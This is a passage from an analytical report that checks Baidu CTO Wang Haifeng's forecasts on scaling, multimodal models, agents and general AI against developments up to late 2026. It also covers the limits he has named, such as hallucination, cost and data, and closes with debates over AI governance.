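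ERNIE 5.0 also makes Wang's argument about mass production more concrete. During training, engineers sometimes switched off some layers or experts so that smaller parts of the network learned to work without the rest. They then extracted a model with 35.8% of the parameters from an experimental version. After further training, it averaged 75.17 on seven benchmarks, compared with 75.55 for the full model. One expensive training run can therefore supply several products, which makes AI cheaper to spread but does not make it more intelligent.

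Wang is listed first among the report's 438 authors, probably more because of his seniority than because he wrote the text, and a paper with so many authors is poor evidence of any one person's opinions. The report's conclusion is also more modest than his speeches, describing the method as a route to the next generation of foundation models. Baidu's suggested citation for the ERNIE 4.5 technical report credits only the "Baidu ERNIE Team", so Wang's part in it is unclear.

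### Li's account of agents in 2026

Wang's own view of agents in 2026 is harder to trace because Li set out Baidu's position at its main events. In May Li argued that competition in AI was moving from models to agents, and made "self-evolution" the theme of his speech, according to TechNode (2026). In November he promised to develop models and agents in parallel so that they evolve together, according to 可杨's *百度发布两款文心应用模型 李彦宏：会坚持“模体并行、协同进化”理念* (2026). That position is close to Wang's in 2024, when he treated agents as something Baidu builds on a foundation model, but it gives agents a larger role in how the models develop.

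Li also gave "evolving" a more definite meaning. In 新华网's *李彦宏首提“组织进化三原则”，判断AI下一幕是智能组织* (2026), he describes companies that set a measurable goal and let AI work towards it in loops. They also write down what their employees know from experience and store it on a shared platform. Baidu had collected more than 20,000 of these "skills". An agent could improve at its job by reading them, even if its model never changed. This is a practical way for an agent to learn after training, but much of the learning is in the company's records, and it is still unclear whether the model itself can learn from experience.

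## His forecasts and the limits he has named, checked against events to late 2026

Wang made four forecasts in his June 2024 keynote and repeated them, slightly changed, in October. He expected the scaling law to hold for several more years and thought language models had plenty of room to improve. He also expected unified multimodal models to become more useful, and agents to mature and lead to a surge of applications. Baidu Tech Salon gives the forecasts in condensed English, so Wang's exact wording is uncertain. The forecast about agents has better support, because Huanqiu had reported in April 2024 that Wang expected them to bring a burst of new applications.

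None of the four includes a number, and only the first has even a rough time limit.

### The scaling law

The best-known version of the law comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues. They found that when data and computation aren't in short supply, a model's loss, which is the natural logarithm of its perplexity, falls roughly in proportion to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Ten times as many parameters multiply the loss by about 0.84. A model with a perplexity of 10 would improve to about 6.9, and a further tenfold increase would bring it to about 5.1. The second step adds ten times as many parameters as the first but improves the model less, so returns from scaling diminish even if the law holds perfectly.

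Wang's forecast could mean only that bigger models trained on more data would keep improving, or it could mean that size would remain the main source of progress. Baidu Tech Salon's summary of the October version also mentions higher-quality data. That makes the forecast harder to refute, because an improvement that came only from cleaner training text would also support it.

Two months later Li Guojie, a prominent computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, suggested that the law might already have hit a ceiling. In *Historic Breakthroughs and Great Challenges in Intelligent Computing Technology* (Li Guojie, 2025), he pointed to slowing gains from pre-training and to a warning from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, that usable new data was nearly exhausted. Some experts expected high-quality text to run out by 2026. But he also compared scaling with Moore's law, the long-running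 growth in the number of transistors on a chip, which companies kept finding ways to extend even though people had been announcing its end for years. He thought models might keep growing for several years too, so he disagreed with Wang less than his talk of a ceiling suggests. He mainly argued that no technology can advance in a single direction forever, and that general AI would need other routes as well.

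Zhu Songchun, who directs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, objects more fundamentally to faith in scale. In *Dark, Beyond Deep* (2020), Zhu and colleagues criticised "big data for small tasks", or training a system on a huge dataset to do one narrow job. They wanted "small data for big tasks", in which a system with common sense does many jobs after little training. Such doubts about language models were common enough in China that Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) wrote a policy brief about them, *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models*.

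One large model can now do many jobs, which resolves half of Zhu's complaint. The other half still applies, because these models need far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. This is a good reason to doubt that scale alone produces human-like intelligence, but it doesn't contradict Wang's forecast, because he predicted only that the law would keep working.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, raises a similar doubt. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that methods relying on computation win out over those that build in human knowledge. Li Guojie reports that Sutton later came to see no future in reaching general AI through language models and preferred LeCun's idea of a world model. If Sutton is right, the law could continue to hold without leading to the general AI Wang expects.

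Progress can also come from better methods, and the scaling law could hold exactly even if they supplied most of it. Suppose a laboratory doubles its computation while better methods make each operation do as much as five did before. The combined effect is equivalent to ten times as much computation. On a logarithmic scale, which suits a power law, the better methods supply about 70% of that gain and the extra hardware about 30%.

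Wang's first forecast is easiest to defend if it means only that scaling still helps. It is less complete as an account of where progress comes from. His list of data and model size omits better methods, which is odd because he gives Baidu's methods so much credit in his speeches. It also omits the computation a model uses while answering, which Li Guojie named as another thing developers could scale up. OpenAI had previewed o1, which uses extra computation in this way, a month before Wang's October speech.

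### Better language models and multimodal models

The second forecast would have failed only if language models had almost stopped improving, and they didn't. "Humanity's Last Exam", by Phan and colleagues, introduced a test of difficult questions from many academic fields in January 2025, and the best models in the paper scored about 9%. In November 2025 Google reported a score of 45.8% for Gemini 3 Pro. The comparison isn't perfect because the newer model could use tools, and a search engine may supply a missing fact. But the model still has to generate the search queries and use the results to answer the question.

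Wang was right about the direction, but he doesn't deserve credit for foreseeing a change of this size, since "plenty of room" would fit a far smaller one. The forecast was also fairly safe. In April 2024 he had announced that ERNIE 4.0 was 52.5% better than at its launch six months earlier, according to Huanqiu. It isn't clear what that percentage measures, but a team that believed it had made such progress had little reason to expect a sudden stop.

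Multimodal models have also become more useful, though not only because developers unified them. *Baidu's Multimodal Bids* covers two models that Baidu introduced at about the same time. ERNIE 5 generates several kinds of media itself. The other model, which is much smaller, joins a vision encoder of 7 billion parameters to a reasoning model that Baidu had built for text alone. The smaller model beat competitors at understanding documents and reasoning about images. The evidence therefore fits the June summary of the forecast, which mentions only "multimodal models", better than the October one, which adds "unified".

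There are also signs of commercial use. At its November 2026 conference, Baidu presented a tool that makes short animated dramas, from first idea to finished film. The video costs 0.2 yuan per second, according to 新华网, so a 90-second episode would cost 18 yuan. People can afford to experiment at that price, but it doesn't show how many viewers want the result.

### The surge in agent applications

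The forecast about agents is the easiest to test, because people can count applications. But Wang gave no date for the surge, so his forecast can't be called late. Robin Li was more specific in March 2025, when he wrote in an article for 人民网, the website of the *People's Daily*, that 2025 might be the year agents took off. In May 2026 he said that the main breakthroughs of the past few years had come largely from better foundation models, but that the logic behind breakout products had changed "this year", according to TechNode's *Baidu Create 2026* (2026). That would make the boom about a year later than he had suggested.

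Caixin's *Baidu CEO Says AI Agents Will Be the Measure of AI Success* (2026) reported that Robin Li, at the same event, proposed measuring success by the number of "daily active agents". He preferred this to token consumption, which in his view measures only the cost of computing. Token consumption can indeed mislead, since an agent stuck in a loop uses more tokens than one that finishes quickly. But Li's measure has a similar weakness, because the stuck agent is also active.

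By that measure, use inside Baidu grew very quickly. In November 2026 the company said that its daily active agents had risen from an average of 5,000 to 37,000 in a year, while the tasks they completed had risen from 84,000 a week to more than a million. Weekly tasks per active agent therefore rose from about 17 to at least 27, so the growth didn't come only from employees using more agents. Baidu also said that Dazi (搭子), its general-purpose agent, had written 90% of the code for the team that develops it. Baidu sells agents, and it is unclear what it counts as a completed task, but these problems are unlikely to account for all of a tenfold increase in tasks.

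Results outside Baidu are more mixed. On 17 November 2026, five days after the company released those figures, Robin Li told a business summit in Shenzhen that most companies had not yet seen meaningful gains in revenue or profit from AI. He warned that if that didn't change, the AI bubble people worry about could become real, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree, Baidu Founders Split AI Outlooks* (2026). A fuller Chinese account, 第一财经's *事关AI，王兴兴、李彦宏最新发声* (2026), adds that he said AI investment was at least doubling each year. Li Guojie had already noted a $600 billion gap between the revenue investors expected from AI and what companies were spending on infrastructure.

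Robin Li explains this by saying that companies haven't reorganised themselves. He compared them to factories that had bought electric motors but didn't yet have assembly lines, at a time when electricity added little to economic growth. Wang had also compared AI to electricity in 2024, arguing that mass production was speeding the arrival of general AI. Both could be right, because Wang was talking about how companies make the technology and Robin Li about what happens when customers try to use it.

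Agents have matured, and people are using many more of them. Robin Li's complaint that revenue is missing doesn't refute Wang's forecast, which was about applications and not profits. But whether the surge in use lasts may depend on that revenue.

### When general AI might arrive

Wang has been more cautious about general AI itself. 环球网 reported that he spoke of a "dawn" (曙光) in September 2023, and he said in October 2024 that it was emerging, but he named no year in either speech, as reported. He doesn't seem to have named one elsewhere, though he may have done so at an event that got less coverage.

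In May 2024, a few weeks before Wang's keynote, Robin Li told the VivaTech conference in Paris that general AI was more than ten years away. Wang has apparently not adopted that estimate publicly. The two positions are compatible, since an early sign of general AI can come long before general AI itself, but an audience would probably have left the two talks with very different expectations.

Robin Li's estimate can't be confirmed before 2034, although general AI could arrive sooner and prove it wrong. The estimate looks riskier than it did in 2024 because scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose from about 9% to 45.8% within ten months. A high exam score isn't the same as general intelligence, but the rise shows that forecasts based on the current pace of progress can be badly wrong.

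Any date for general AI also depends on how it is defined. Li Guojie points out that it has no strict definition and advises people not to worry too much about when it will arrive, because he expects it to come gradually. A system could be called general if it solves every problem that people can solve, or if it tries to solve any problem within the range of its senses. Large models come fairly close to the second definition for questions in text, but the first is far more demanding. Wang's two criteria set no standard of performance, so they wouldn't settle the matter even if he attached a year to them.

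### The limits he has named

Wang seldom says outright what large models can't do. He usually presents an improvement, from which a listener can work out the problem.

He has given factual errors the most attention. At Baidu's annual conference in November 2024, he described a form of retrieval augmentation that optimises understanding, retrieval and generation together, according to 环球网. Optimising them together makes sense because a model that misreads a question will search for the wrong thing, and good writing can't fix an answer based on the wrong page.

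He extended the method to pictures. An image model asked for a particular bridge may draw a convincing one that doesn't exist. Baidu's system first works out whether the user wants an exact likeness or something freer. It then finds reference images for the details that must be right and uses them to generate the picture.

Retrieval can't remove every error of this kind. The University of Hong Kong's business school (2025) tested how well 37 Chinese and American models avoid hallucination, or plausible output that is false or departs from its context. It distinguished factual hallucinations, which conflict with the real world, from faithfulness hallucinations, which conflict with the material or instructions the model was given. Retrieval helps mainly with factual hallucinations, and a model given a page with the date 1998 on it can still write 1989.

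Two versions of GPT-5 came first in the test. ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro did best among the Chinese models but was still well behind the leaders. The school published its results on 9 September 2025, the day Wang announced that ERNIE X1.1 had become more factually accurate. It described hallucination as a key obstacle to trusting such systems. Wang was therefore working on a problem that the whole industry shared.

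For reasoning, he has proposed extra training in "thinking" and the use of tools. In a demonstration in April 2024, an agent helped someone pack for a business trip. It used tools to look up the week's weather and draw a temperature chart with a code interpreter, then relied on the model's own judgment to choose suitable clothes.

Wang's answer to high costs is efficiency, and he gives figures for faster training and inference. Li Guojie gives estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and $191 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Li also says that computing centres serving mainly businesses typically used only 10% to 15% of their capacity. This suggests that the industry could save a lot without new technology, though the figure isn't comparable with Baidu's effective training rate, which covers only machines already assigned to a training run.

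Data is the limit Wang has been least explicit about. Baidu uses one model's output to train the next, so errors could pass between them. Li Guojie compares this risk to mad cow disease, which spread when farmers fed cattle the remains of other cattle.

### Principles and risks

At the October 2024 forum Wang also attended a session on AI governance and international trust. According to Baidu Tech Salon, he said that AI should be people-centred, follow the principle of "AI for good" and rely on innovation. The first two ideas also appear in the Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, so they are weak evidence of his personal views. They are also too broad for an engineer at Baidu to use in deciding what not to build.

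In the reports of these speeches, Wang does not link general AI to any specific risk, such as unemployment, misuse or loss of human control. The reports are short and could have left out such a remark, and a company's technology chief has obvious reasons to talk about other things. But Robin Li went a little further in his 2025 article, acknowledging ethical problems and the need for some workers to change jobs.

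Li Guojie went much further, arguing that people want AI systems to be autonomous enough to cope with complicated surroundings but also want to control them, and that they cannot fully have both. He wanted explicit bans on some kinds of autonomous AI, and strong supervision, as with nuclear weapons and gene editing. This matters for Wang's forecast about agents, because the autonomy that lets an agent choose its own tools and try again after a failure makes it both more useful and harder to control.
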